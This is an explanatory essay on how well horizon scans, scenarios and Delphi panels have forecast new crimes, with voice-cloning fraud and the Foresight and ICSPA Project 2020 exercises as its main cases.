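# Forecasting new AI-enabled crimes before they appear

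## What does it mean to forecast a crime that has not yet appeared?

Forecasting new crime types means saying in advance which kinds of crime will appear, when, and how common they will become. Criminologists, police forces and government planners have tried it for decades, because protection takes time to build. Police software that estimates where the next burglary will happen, or who will commit it, learns from thousands of past burglaries, but a crime that nobody has yet committed has no records to learn from. Much of the current effort concerns crime that involves artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, police and governments have so far been reactive in identifying new forms of crime, according to Johnson (2024), in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*.

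### One crime in four stages

In voice-cloning fraud, the offender uses software to imitate someone the victim trusts, then asks for money. The underlying idea was public by 1999, when the Washington Post described "voice morphing" at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. According to a later account on the website Privacy SOS, the technology used a ten-minute recording to make a former commander of US special operations forces appear to announce a coup. A writer at Route Fifty (2007) remarked that accurate voice synthesis, if anyone perfected it, could matter for "crime, terror and pranksterism", but did not say when this might happen or how likely it was.

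In 2015, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham used an off-the-shelf tool to convert one person's speech into another person's voice, and found that a few minutes of the victim's audio were enough. Automated voice-checking systems, like those banks were adopting to identify callers, rejected fewer than 10 to 20% of the fakes for most victims. In two online studies with about 100 people, listeners rejected the fakes about half the time. The team warned that an attacker could impersonate someone in a live phone call to an acquaintance. Three years later, two speakers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, gave a similar warning about phone calls and voicemail, which Tom's Guide covered in *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own*.

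The first case with a detailed public account took place in March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised the slight accent and the melody of the voice, and paid. He refused a second payment because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the new call came from an Austrian number. The firm's insurer is the source for all of this, as reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The insurer's fraud expert believed the caller had used commercial voice software, but investigators identified no suspect who could confirm it.

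This may not have been the first such fraud. In July 2019 the security company Symantec said it had seen three cases of what seemed to be faked chief executives' voices, according to the BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'*. An official at Europol, the European police agency, told the Journal that earlier attacks might have gone unreported or unrecognised. So anyone who forecasts the first case of a crime is in practice forecasting the first report of one. Another large case came in early 2020, when a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates transferred $35 million after a call in a cloned voice, according to *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* by the accountants' institute ICAEW.

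By 2025 the crime was common enough to appear in official statistics. The FBI's complaint centre gave AI its own section in its annual report for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, well under 1% of the total. That figure excludes victims who did not realise the voice was fake or did not complain. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a typical case from May 2026. A Californian mother heard what seemed to be her kidnapped daughter crying, followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, although her daughter had been at work all day.

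Somebody who set out in 1999 to "forecast voice-clone fraud" could therefore have meant four different things:

- **That the crime is conceivable.** This was easy to say and it was right, but it gave a company nothing to act on for twenty years.
- **When the technology will work.** This is a question about engineering: the year in which an ordinary tool fools ordinary listeners. It took about sixteen years.
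- **When an offender will first use it on a real victim.** This depends on people as well as tools, since somebody must find the new method more rewarding than the old ones. It took about four years more.
- **How common it will become.** This depends heavily on price and ease of use, and it took another six years to show in the FBI's figures.

The last of these is easy to get wrong even when the crime is already known. In 2019 a data scientist told the BBC that training a good voice model cost thousands of pounds and typically needed hours of clean audio. A forecaster who assumed those requirements would not change would have expected the crime to be rare and to target rich companies. By 2026, Arshad reports, a three-second clip could be enough for a convincing clone, and the victims included families.

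### What counts as a new AI-enabled crime

AI-enabled crime is crime in which an AI system is the tool, the target or the pretext. It is the tool when a criminal uses it to clone a voice. It is the target when someone corrupts the data it learns from or feeds it malicious inputs, both examples given in *AI crime* (Maras, 2026). It is the pretext when a swindler sells shares in an AI trading program that does not exist. Maras instead divides AI crime into crimes against, using, in and by the machine. The last group covers offences that an autonomous system commits itself, which Maras treats as a future possibility. Such offences would fit the three-role definition poorly, because a human might not have chosen the AI as a tool.

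A crime type is new if its method, target or scale has not been seen before, whether or not the law already has a name for it. The fraud of 2019 was an old offence with a new method. Cars were a new target, and the criminologist Ken Pease noted that nobody recorded a car theft in the 1850s. Investment fraud is an example of new scale. SecureWorld reports that offenders now use AI chat tools to hold thousands of personal conversations with victims at once. Sometimes no law covers the new conduct yet, and a legislature has to create the offence.

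The required contents of a forecast depend on what is new about the crime. One reported case is enough to show that a new method is in use. If only the scale is new, the crime already exists, so the forecaster has to set a numerical threshold for what counts as a real change.

### The crime harvest

Many new crimes follow a pattern that Pease named the "crime harvest". A company designs a product without considering crime, offenders exploit it on a large scale, and nobody adds protection until afterwards. In *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001/02), Ekblom ranks reacting after the harvest as the least desirable course, scanning for new threats and spreading the alert as better, and anticipation as best.

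The early mobile phone is the standard example. Each analogue phone regularly broadcast its telephone number and electronic serial number to the nearest mast. Anyone with a radio scanner costing about £1,000 could pick up both, program them into another handset and make calls at the subscriber's expense. Changing a handset's identity in this way, known as re-chipping, also gave a stolen phone a clean record. Pricing also made theft more attractive. A stolen video recorder earned a thief about £50, while a stolen phone could bring up to £250 more in commissions when someone reconnected it to a network.

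In June 1995 the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1995) put the cost of mobile phone crime at £100–200 million a year and reported that its growth had surprised the industry. When companies limited what new subscribers could do before paying a first bill, small-scale fraud fell, but organised groups began committing more sophisticated fraud. Re-chipping, or reprogramming a phone's identity, was still legal, and *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) records that Parliament banned it only in 2002. The industry had run an international blacklist of stolen handsets since 1996, but by 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to it, and thieves got round it by reprogramming the phones.

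*Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) reports that phone cloning and related frauds cost the US industry about $800 million a year by 1995, and that technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated them by the end of the decade. It found little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of phone fraud. A forecast that extended the 1995 trend to 2000 would have been badly wrong, because the losses gave companies a reason to stop the fraud.

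Voice cloning has some of the same features. When Consumer Reports tested six cloning products in 2025, four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed; according to Arshad, users only had to tick a box. The pattern is a good guide to where crime may appear but a poor guide to when, or how much. A list of products that attracted crime also cannot show what share of new products will.

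### Forecasts, scenarios and worries

Horizon scanning, one recurring method for looking ahead, is a systematic search of research, patents, news and expert opinion for early signs of change. The OSPAs' *Horizon scanning* (2022) summarises a panel on which Ekblom said that no single technique is best and advised using several.

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions over several rounds. Before each new round they see the group's earlier answers and may change their own.

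A crime script is a step-by-step description of how offenders prepare a type of crime, commit it and profit from it. For voice-clone fraud, the steps would include collecting audio, cloning the voice, choosing the victim, making the call and moving the money.

None of these methods produces a forecast by itself. They often produce a scenario, a story of a possible future that usually has no probability attached. In 2019 Irakli Beridze, head of a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, told the Wall Street Journal to "imagine a video call" with a chief executive's voice and familiar expressions, and said the victim would have no doubts at all. In 2024 fraudsters did almost exactly this to the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. They faked its chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call and took HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Beridze had anticipated a real kind of fraud,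 but because he gave no date or probability, his scenario can't be scored as a success, and it couldn't have been scored as a failure if no such fraud had happened.

A ranking by concern, such as the one researchers at University College London made of AI crimes in 2020, combines how likely each crime is with how much harm it would do. An improbable crime can therefore rank first because it would be so harmful.

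A forecast that anyone can check has four parts: an event, a date, a probability and a source that will settle it. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% probability that the FBI's report for 2027 will show at least $20 million in losses to distress scams. The date is the end of 2027, and the source is the FBI's report. Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for which evidence settles the question. They should also cover what happens if the FBI stops publishing the figure.

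A forecast should specify its data source as carefully as the event it predicts. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults, puts the number of US scam victims that year at 15 million, or 6% of adults. About 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake, according to Arshad. If each victim suffered one scam, that makes roughly 1.8 million AI scams, about eighty times the number of AI-related complaints the FBI received. A forecast of "at least 100,000 AI-enabled scams in the United States in 2025" would have been wrong by the FBI's count but right by the survey-based estimate.

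With these parts in place, each forecast can be marked against events.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | A crime that someone forecast and that came in time | A forecast made in 2018 that a company would report a voice-clone fraud by the end of 2019 |
| Miss | A crime that came without a forecast | The British mobile phone crime wave, for the industry it surprised |
| False alarm | A crime that someone forecast and that did not come in time | A forecast made in 1999 that the first voice-clone fraud would come to light by 2005 |
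| Base rate | How often events of the kind happen anyway | The 6% of US adults whom scammers defrauded in 2025, in Gallup's estimate |

Ekblom points out that both kinds of error cost money, because a miss leaves people unprotected and a false alarm wastes protection. A forecaster could avoid every miss by predicting every crime imaginable, but this would produce many false alarms. A list of successful forecasts therefore proves little without a list of the failures.

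Comparing a forecast with the base rate helps show whether it took skill. Predicting that about 6% of American adults will lose money to scams next year shows no skill, because it repeats last year's figure. A crime that has never happened has no base rate, so the forecaster has to borrow one from similar events, such as how often a fraud technique shown in a laboratory reached a real victim within five years. Two careful people may choose different comparisons and start from very different numbers.

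One event cannot show whether "40%" was a good estimate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Scoring formulas such as the Brier score can then summarize those forecasts in a single number.

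## How well did horizon scans and scenarios foresee new crimes?

Some horizon scans and scenarios covered periods that have now ended, so we can check whether the crimes they named appeared. A British government panel began work in 1999 and looked up to 20 years ahead, and in 2013 a European group published cybercrime scenarios for 2020, though it insisted that it was not making predictions.

### The steps of a scan

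A scan begins with sources that record new technology before it goes on sale. In *The Next Fifty Years of Tech*, Victoria Baines (2024) describes how, in law enforcement, she analysed patents, read academic papers and followed media coverage to learn what people were working on. In her experience, criminals used most new technology as soon as they could get it. Voice cloning fits that pattern only loosely, since the first known fraud came about four years after the first working tool.

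The scanner then discards most of what the search returns. For *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, a Norwegian scan of June 2026, Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti searched two databases for papers on AI and cyberattacks and found 305 records. They cut these to 127 by reading the titles, to 47 by reading the abstracts and to 18 by reading the full texts. They kept only accessible papers in English that dealt with the subject in substance and came from publications of sufficient standing. These rules are sensible for a literature review, but they exclude police bulletins and forum posts, which may well contain the first sign of a new crime.

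Experts then meet to decide which developments matter and which of those cannot be predicted. The British government's Foresight programme, which studies long-term change, held three such workshops in late 2003 for a project on trust and crime online. In *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention*, Botterman, Cave and colleagues (2004) reported three uncertainties from the workshops: how society would balance security against privacy, how far it would depend on complex, vulnerable computer systems, and who would take responsibility for countering online threats.

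The team builds its scenarios from this material. In Botterman and colleagues' scheme, anything both important and certain goes into every scenario, important uncertainties vary between scenarios, and unimportant details add colour. Baines argues for writing stories because technologies affect one another, so someone who studies AI or social media alone will miss crimes that depend on a combination. She then checks the time frames with industry and other experts, for example through a Delphi survey.

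The team writes the report last and may send a draft to outside reviewers. The procedure doesn't require anyone to write down a probability or keep a list of the signs the team discarded. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether the team missed a crime that later appeared or noticed it and thought it unimportant.

### What a British panel expected in 2000

Foresight set up its Crime Prevention Panel in April 1999 for three years, according to Hansard (2002), the UK Parliament's record. The panel published its first findings, *Just Around the Corner*, in March 2000, according to *Crime, technology and the future* (Davis and Pease, 2001), and its final report that December. It assumed that crime would always be either acquisitive, like theft and fraud, or expressive, like violence and vandalism, and asked how new technology and social change would affect both.

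The table compares the five broad expectations in the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel's *Turning the Corner* (2000) with what happened by 2020. The table's figures for fraud, theft and violence come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police.

| What the panel expected | What had happened by 2020 | Verdict |
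|---|---|---|
| Technology will let an individual commit much more far-reaching crime | In 2015 a few teenagers and young men took data on about 157,000 customers of the telecoms company TalkTalk | Right |
| Crime will become global faster than the police can prepare | Fraudsters abroad reached British victims online, and few cases ended in a charge | Right, though nobody set a measure |
| Proof of identity will become a main way of reducing crime | Chip-and-PIN cards cut fraud in shops, but card fraud grew online | Partly right |
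| Electronic crime will go on spreading | Fraud, much of it online, made up over a third of all the crime in the survey | Right |
| Property crime may fall while violent crime rises | Burglary and car crime fell steeply, but violence fell by more than half | Half right |

The panel did not quantify any of these predictions. Crime was already becoming more electronic and more international in 2000, so almost any further growth would have confirmed three of the five. The survey also had no fraud figures for 2000, so it cannot show how much of the later total was growth since then.

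The panel's expectation about property crime and violence was testable, and the half about violence was wrong. The survey had shown both kinds of crime falling since the mid-1990s, so simply extending the two trends would have produced a better forecast. The panel expected violence to rise partly because tighter limits on who may use goods, services and buildings could cause social unrest. The limits spread without such unrest. However, violence recorded by the police rose sharply during the 2010s, largely because forces got better at recording it. The forecast would have counted as correct if the panel had named police records as the measure.

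The government responded mainly with more study. Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, told Parliament in 2002 that the panel's work had led to a framework for a national e-crime strategy, research projects, and a review of gaps in British research on crime prevention. One project examined whether manufacturers could follow a "crime-proofing" code and what would lead them to adopt it. Such a code would have addressed the crime harvest at its source, but it was still being studied three years after the panel first met.

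### What the 2004 scenarios missed

Foresight's next attempt was the project on online trust whose workshops Botterman and colleagues attended. It reported in June 2004 with three scenarios set in 2018. Officials, business people and civil society groups had played each one as a seminar game, imagining they lived in 2018 and looking back at what Britain should have done earlier. Botterman and colleagues held that even the most likely future is very unlikely, and did not claim that any of the three might actually happen. Nobody can mark such scenarios right or wrong, but we can still ask what the project overlooked.

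Foresight assessed its own project in the *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention Mid-Term Review* (2009). Officials approached about 140 experts, and roughly 30% contributed. An important criticism was that the project had settled its findings in 2003, a year too early. Until then, hackers had mostly attacked prominent targets to impress one another. Around that time, organised groups began stealing quietly from huge numbers of small victims through phishing and cloned bank cards, avoiding attention because it was bad for business. The project had a 15-year horizon but missed this change, which was already happening as the findings were written.

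The three uncertainties help explain the omission. They concern how society would run and protect its computer systems, not why people commit crimes with computers or how they make money from it. The scenarios could therefore differ on all three and still leave out the change that mattered most to victims.

Government departments made limited use of the work. Foresight's *Cyber trust and crime prevention* (2006) records that the Cabinet Office planned six workshops to apply the scenarios to policy, of which three took place. According to the later review, departments had largely put the project aside by 2009, mainly because of staff turnover. Most of the officials who had worked with it had moved on, and their successors had never heard of it. Researchers benefited more, and the public bodies that fund British research credited the project with influencing, directly or indirectly, about £60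 million of funding.

### Project 2020 and its 84 percent

In 2012 the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA) started Project 2020 with Europol and the security company Trend Micro. Baines, then at Europol, directed it. According to Dark Reading's *Europol to Lead International Cyber Security Protection Alliance Consultation*, she said at the launch that criminals could still surprise the police and that the participating groups could put an end to this.

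ICSPA's white paper *Project 2020* explains its method in an appendix. Trend Micro first summarised reports from internet security companies to establish which threats were current in 2012. A Europol team of analysts, technical experts and lawyers then reviewed scientific abstracts and other public material, and two workshops added outside views. *Project 2020* maps how the developments depended on one another and tells three stories. In one, a 23-year-old called Kinuko wears contact lenses that lay data over the street, and worries that someone could tamper with the system that runs her great-grandfather's home. Another follows a manufacturer and its communications provider. The third is set in an invented country where an attack on a transport control centre has killed people. A panel of outside experts reviewed the draft.

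The stories are described as "plausible in some parts of the world, as opposed to inevitable in all". After 2020, however, the participants checked their own forecasts and found that 84 percent of the cybercrimes they had anticipated had appeared, according to a report of a talk by Baines from the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG.

M3AAWG does not report how many crimes the 84% covers. The white paper lists 17 threats that "may be more apparent" by 2020, but 14 out of 17 is 82% and 15 is 88%, so the participants must have counted from a different list or split some items. The standard for a correct forecast is clearer, since Baines told SC Magazine in *From a tech explosion to accidental cyberattacks* (2021) that the overwhelming majority of the threats were present "in some form, at least, by 2020".

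The project's technology forecasts show how much the score depends on the wording of that test. According to Dark Reading's *Automation & Pervasive, Connected Technology to Pose Cyber Threats in 2030* (2021), a review of the project found that 9 of its 19 technology predictions (47%) had become mainstream by 2020 and that 17 (89%) had come true to some extent.

The participants also marked their own work, and they chose both the list and the pass mark after the outcomes were known. People who have spent months on a scenario tend to recognise it in later events. An outside marker using a rule set in 2013 might have reached a similar figure, but nobody set such a rule at the time.

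The more serious problem is the base rate. Types of cybercrime rarely die out in eight years, so a forecaster in 2012 could have scored well by copying the current list. The ICSPA white paper sorts the threats in its stories into seven categories, such as intrusion, espionage and data destruction, and states that the "vast majority" were already present to some degree in 2012. Its 22 headings for the threat landscape of that year can be used to test the copying strategy. Eleven of them reappear in almost the same words in a similar list for 2020, compiled by Baines and Ferguson (2021) in *Project 2030*, including data-stealing trojans, crime as a service and social engineering. Others reappear under new names.

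### A recount

Eight of the 17 listed threats were already current in 2012:

- a market in stolen and counterfeit virtual goods
- computing services that shelter criminals
- electronic attacks on critical infrastructure
- theft of very small payments
- feuds between cybercrime gangs
- intelligence gathering by criminals
- targeted identity theft
- manipulation of reputations

Some of the crimes ICSPA forecast had already happened. Dutch police arrested a teenager in 2007 over furniture stolen in the online game Habbo Hotel, and the Stuxnet worm had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges by 2010. ICSPA expected such crimes to become "mature", "advanced" or "sophisticated", but set no threshold for any of those words.

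The other nine were new, or nearly so, when the authors wrote.

| Threat that was new in 2012 | What had happened by the end of 2020 | Did it come? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse of drones and robots | Gangs flew drugs into British prisons by drone | Yes |
| Attacks that flood websites from cloud servers | In 2014 attackers took over cloud servers and used them this way | Yes |
| Networks of hijacked machines move from devices to the cloud | Criminals hijacked cloud servers, but the huge Mirai network of 2016 ran on cameras and routers | Partly |
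| Violence through computers, and "malware for humans" | In 2016 someone sent a journalist with epilepsy a flashing image that set off a seizure, but no case of malware in a patient's implant came to light | Partly |
| Faked biometrics to defeat login checks | Hackers fooled a phone's fingerprint sensor in 2013, and criminals made little use of the trick | Mostly in demonstrations |
| Hacks of cars and wearables that cause physical harm | Researchers took remote control of a Jeep in 2015 | Only in demonstrations |
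| Fraud through augmented reality | Few people wore augmented reality displays | No |
| Physical attacks on data centres and internet exchanges | Arsonists burned phone masts in 2020, but data centres saw no such wave | No |
| A market in devices that block mood recognition, remote presence and contactless signals | Shops sold sleeves that block contactless readers, and little else | No |

Two of the nine new threats clearly appeared (22%). Counting the eight old threats and the two partial cases as well gives 12 out of 17 (71%). If "in some form" also covers what hackers and researchers had shown to be possible, the total is 14 out of 17 (82%), which is close to the participants' own figure. Most of the successes in these two higher figures are old threats, which needed no foresight. Another scorer might classify an item or two differently, and a warning occasionally helps to prevent the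 crime it describes, but these effects are small compared with the gap between 22% and 82%.

The two clear hits deserve some credit. Drones were still expensive and unfamiliar in 2012, and it was not obvious that prison smugglers would take to using them. Several of the false alarms depended on products such as augmented reality lenses reaching ordinary people by 2020. The paper admitted that its rates of uptake "may seem somewhat ambitious" and defended them on the ground that technology usually outruns expectations, but consumer hardware did not.

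### The crimes that Project 2020 left out

The white paper could have an 84% success rate and still have missed every important new crime of the decade, because the rate leaves out crimes that nobody listed. Finding those misses requires starting with the crimes of 2020 and looking for them in the white paper.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, does not appear there, and neither does any other kind of online extortion. *IOCTA 2020* (2020), Europol's yearly assessment of organised crime on the internet, listed ransomware among the top threats. Ransomware was already known when the project was under way. In February 2013 Europol's cybercrime centre, in the same building as the project's authors, helped Spanish police break up a gang that locked computers with a fake police notice and demanded a fine.

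Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as an executive or supplier and redirects a payment, is nearly absent. The text mentions impostors who pose as suppliers, but they are activists trying to sabotage a product. It also mentions that criminals will keep tricking employees. The FBI put losses to business email compromise at about $1.8 billion in 2020. SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to transfer a victim's number and then uses it to break into accounts, is not named, though "targeted identity theft" arguably covers it.

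The scenarios omit child sexual abuse, although Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2020* (2020) has headings on the growing quantity of abuse material, on livestreaming becoming mainstream and on the trade in such material as an emerging threat. The omission was partly a matter of scope, because the scenarios were designed to concentrate on the criminal and economic side of cybersecurity. A government that relied on them as a guide to online crime would still have been unprepared for such abuse.

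The white paper came closer to foreseeing cryptojacking and political influence operations. Cryptojackers secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency, and the paper includes the category "misuse of processing power". It also includes "sophisticated reputation manipulation", which is at least related to the influence campaigns that troubled elections from 2016.

Ransomware and business email compromise needed very little new technology, since encryption and email were already old. The business model changed as criminals learned to pick victims who could pay a great deal, and cryptocurrency gave extortionists a convenient way to collect. Project 2020 did foresee the spread of virtual currencies, and one of its stories includes a theft of millions of units of an invented coin called the Ochip. But it treated the currency as something to steal and overlooked its use for collecting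 payments. The 2004 project had also misjudged how criminals would make money. Patents and scientific abstracts are good sources on what machines will do, but they offer little guidance on which crimes will be profitable.

### Project 2030 and a scan from 2026

Baines repeated the exercise with Rik Ferguson of Trend Micro. They kept the three viewpoints of citizen, company and state. According to Trend Micro's *A Glimpse into the Future* (2021), their sources again included threat reports, scientific abstracts and patents. They added a survey of experts and a live poll on when particular technologies would arrive.

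Some of the resulting forecasts are fairly definite. Tom's Guide's *Robots may take over cybercrime by 2030, researchers say* (2021) lists deepfakes in workplace video calls, software that holds whole conversations with victims to cheat them, and the decline of ransomware that encrypts files, as criminals find it more effective to threaten a company's automated processes. The first two had happened by 2026, in the Arup fraud and in scams that use AI chat tools on thousands of people at once. But criminals had already used what seemed to be cloned voices in 2019, and Baines and Ferguson's own review of threats in 2020 included deepfakes, so these were good forecasts that a known method would grow. The ransomware forecast is bolder and runs to 2030.

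Attacks through augmented reality lenses and implants were forecast to arrive by 2020, did not, and are now forecast for a later date. The new forecast may turn out to be right, and the first may only have been too early. But if forecasters can move a threat to the next report whenever it fails to appear, nobody will ever count it as a false alarm.

The survey looks like a small step towards probabilities. Dark Reading reports that 63% of respondents agreed that by 2030 cybersecurity would "largely consist of AI offense and defense". That figure measures agreement, not the probability that the statement will come true. If the 63% each thought it 60% likely and the rest thought it 10% likely, the group's average probability would be about 42%. No one defined "largely", so people could reasonably disagree in 2030 about whether the prediction had come true.

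Five years later, Helgeland and colleagues used much the same approach for AI cyberattacks. From 18 papers, they concluded that current threats mainly involve deceiving people and attacking AI models, while later threats may include fully autonomous attacks and AI that runs on quantum computers. They wrote three scenarios and interviewed experts about whether these were plausible and relevant. They acknowledge the limits of this approach and distinguish foresight, which explores several possible futures, from prediction, which plans for the most likely one.

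Expert interviews can rule out technically absurd scenarios, but they cannot establish that a plausible crime will happen, or when. They also do little to catch omissions, because the experts respond to the scenarios they are shown. Project 2020 had a similar safeguard in its international review panel, which approved scenarios that featured fraud through augmented reality, yet the white paper did not mention ransomware.

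## How well have Delphi panels predicted crime?

Members of a Delphi panel can name threats themselves instead of reacting to scenarios someone else wrote. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method around 1950 for military questions. Criminologists and police forces have used it since at least the 1980s, so the target dates of some of their forecasts have now passed.

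### The procedure, round by round

*The future of netcrime now* (Morris, 2004) describes a Delphi survey by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, that ran from October 2002 to February 2003 and asked what forms internet crime would take in three to five years.

The organisers begin by choosing the panel. Morris considers this the most important step, because no method can make up for poorly informed answers. The Home Office invited 73 people and 48 took part. About a third came from computer security, and most of the others from policing, universities and fraud investigation.

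In the opening round, panellists answer broad questions in their own words, and the organisers then merge overlapping answers. The Home Office panel wrote about 2,500 comments, which three researchers merged into 425 items, including 101 possible crimes. They worked together because merging takes judgement, and a careless merger can lose an original idea.

Next, the panellists rate every item and comment on the reasons that others gave. They don't know who else is on the panel, so nobody has to defer to a senior police officer or the most confident speaker. The comments also spread knowledge that only some panellists had. For example, a fraud investigator may learn from a network engineer that a particular attack is already cheap.

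In a full Delphi, the organisers then show everyone the group's ratings and ask for fresh ones, sometimes more than once. Anonymity also lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The organisers usually stop when the answers settle. The Home Office panel rated each item only once, and even so 10 of its 48 members had dropped out by the questionnaire on crimes. Each extra round takes more of the experts' time, and those who leave may hold different views from those who stay.

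### What happens to five estimates

Suppose a bank asks five experts what percentage of the frauds its customers report next year will involve a cloned voice.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 19 | 10 | 3 |

Expert E talks to victims every day and has heard several cloned voices. The other four experts find E's estimate extreme, and E moves towards theirs because they disagree. By the third round the panel has nearly reached a consensus.

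Now suppose the true figure turns out to be 18%. The average was 10 points too low in the first round and is 11.6 points too low in the third, although the experts agree far more closely. The reason is a piece of arithmetic that holds for any group:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the group's average

The group's squared error rose from 146 − 46 = 100 in round one to 135.6 − 1.04 = 134.56 in round three. The members became slightly more accurate individually, but their estimates lost most of the spread that had been cancelling out part of their error.

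If the true figure had been 6%, the same three rounds would have produced an accurate forecast. The experts would have given the same answers, so the bank cannot tell from the panel's agreement whether the forecast is right. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy before any feedback. In early experiments at RAND, the average first-round error rose with the spread of the answers. The procedure narrows that spread by the last round, so close agreement then is weaker evidence.

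### An American panel from 1986

The best-known Delphi study of crime is William Tafoya's doctoral work, *Delphi Forecast of the Future of Law Enforcement* (Tafoya, 1986). Tafoya, who taught at the FBI's academy, used a national telephone survey to identify 300 experts, then chose eight scholars and seven law enforcement specialists from among them. The panel answered anonymously by post over four rounds. In the first round they listed the topics they thought vital, and in the other three they chose between fixed answers on 25 items. The themes included traditional crime, high technology and alternative forms of policing. The panel reached consensus on 17 items.

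In February 1989, Tafoya presented forecasts to California's police chiefs as the consensus of the 15 experts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Police Chiefs Warned of Crimes of the Future*. The table combines these forecasts with the two dated forecasts in the study's official abstract.

| Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime will emerge as a threat to the US economy and security by 1990 | A self-spreading program disrupted thousands of computers in 1988, but large losses came later | Right in kind, probably late |
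| Urban unrest will cause massive civil disorder by 1999 | Riots in Los Angeles killed more than 50 people in 1992 | Partly right |
| Riots in 1999 will exceed those of the 1960s | No comparable riots took place that year | Wrong |
| By 1995 white supremacists will have increased their terrorist acts by 50% over 1984 | The FBI recorded 13 terrorist incidents of all kinds in 1984 and one in 1995 | Wrong |
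| White supremacists will be the greatest terrorist threat by far in 1995 | Anti-government extremists killed 168 people in Oklahoma City | Arguable |
| Private security firms will "eventually" do as much as half of police work | The forecast has no date | Impossible to mark |
| In about 60 years, big police departments will no longer need universities for significant research | The deadline is around 2049 | Still open |

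None of the five forecasts that have fallen due clearly came true. The one about computer crime came closest, but Congress had passed the first federal computer crime law in 1984, so the panel was forecasting the growth of a known offence. Its date also looks early, because in January 1995 Tafoya was still saying in a magazine article that it would not "be long before the bad guys outstrip our ability to keep up". The article, which is in a database of predictions at Elon University, also reported that nobody knew how much computer crime there was, though experts put the damage in the billions of dollars. Anyone checking the forecast in 1990 would have had no reliable figure to use.

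Whether the forecast of disorder came true depends on a small difference in wording. The abstract predicts unrest "by 1999", and the 1992 Los Angeles riots arguably fit that. The newspaper reports a prediction of riots in 1999 that would surpass those of the 1960s. The Los Angeles riots came too early to fit that version and were too small, since disorder had spread to more than 100 cities in 1968 alone. Tafoya does deserve credit for the cause he identified. He told the chiefs that heavy-handed policing could push cities into disorder, and the 1992 riots began after a jury acquitted officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist.

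The accuracy of the forecast about white supremacists depends on the measure. The forecast was plainly wrong by the number of attacks but looks better by the number of deaths. The result also depends on whether Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, counts as a white supremacist. He admired a white-supremacist novel but attacked a federal building out of hatred for the government.

The talk to the chiefs, as the newspaper reported it, also failed to predict the largest change in American crime over the following decade, a fall of about 40% in the murder rate between 1991 and 1999. Many other forecasters in the early 1990s shared the panel's pessimism and expected violence to keep rising. Experts who read the same statistics and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, and anonymous questionnaires do not prevent that.

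### Who sits on the panel

*Future of High-Technology Crime* (Coutorie, 1995) tested how much the choice of experts matters by running two panels, one of nine people with traditional law enforcement backgrounds and one of seven skilled hackers, some of whom had broken the law. The law enforcement panel expected criminals to use computers mainly as tools for committing other crimes, while the hackers expected computers and stored data to be the target. Both kinds of crime grew enormously over the next 25 years. But each panel had reached its own consensus, and a police chief deciding what to prepare for in 1995 would have received opposite advice from the two.

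The Home Office decided not to invite hackers to its survey because it could not check their competence and worried about confidentiality. Its panel rated how significant each threat would be in three to five years compared with the present, on a scale from 1 ("highly significant") through 3 ("no change") to 5 ("insignificant"). Morris did not define these terms, since the ratings were only meant to rank the threats. The 101 crimes received average scores between 1.88 and 3.06, and only 5% of the individual ratings predicted that a threat would shrink. Morris concluded that no item stood out.

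A few of the ratings can still be compared with the years up to 2008:

- **Stealing phones to use the payment details on them** scored 1.96, among the ten most worrying threats, but few people in Britain kept a wallet on their phone by then.
- **Diverting shoppers to fake payment pages** scored 2.44, slightly less worrying than average. Fake websites became one of the main tools of online fraud, and British losses to online banking fraud rose from about £12 million in 2004 to about £52 million in 2008.
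- **Extortion by threatening to corrupt data** scored 2.69, near the bottom. Ransomware was still rare in 2008, so the low rating was reasonable for the period, though it would have misled anyone planning for the following decade.

The panel listed fake payment pages, which the Foresight project of the same period missed. But seven of its ten most worrying threats concerned child abuse online, and Morris wondered whether media coverage had influenced the scores. Some of the crimes the panel forecast also turned out to be happening already. During the few months of the survey, offences that had seemed new in the first round appeared in technical journals, and some reached the courts.

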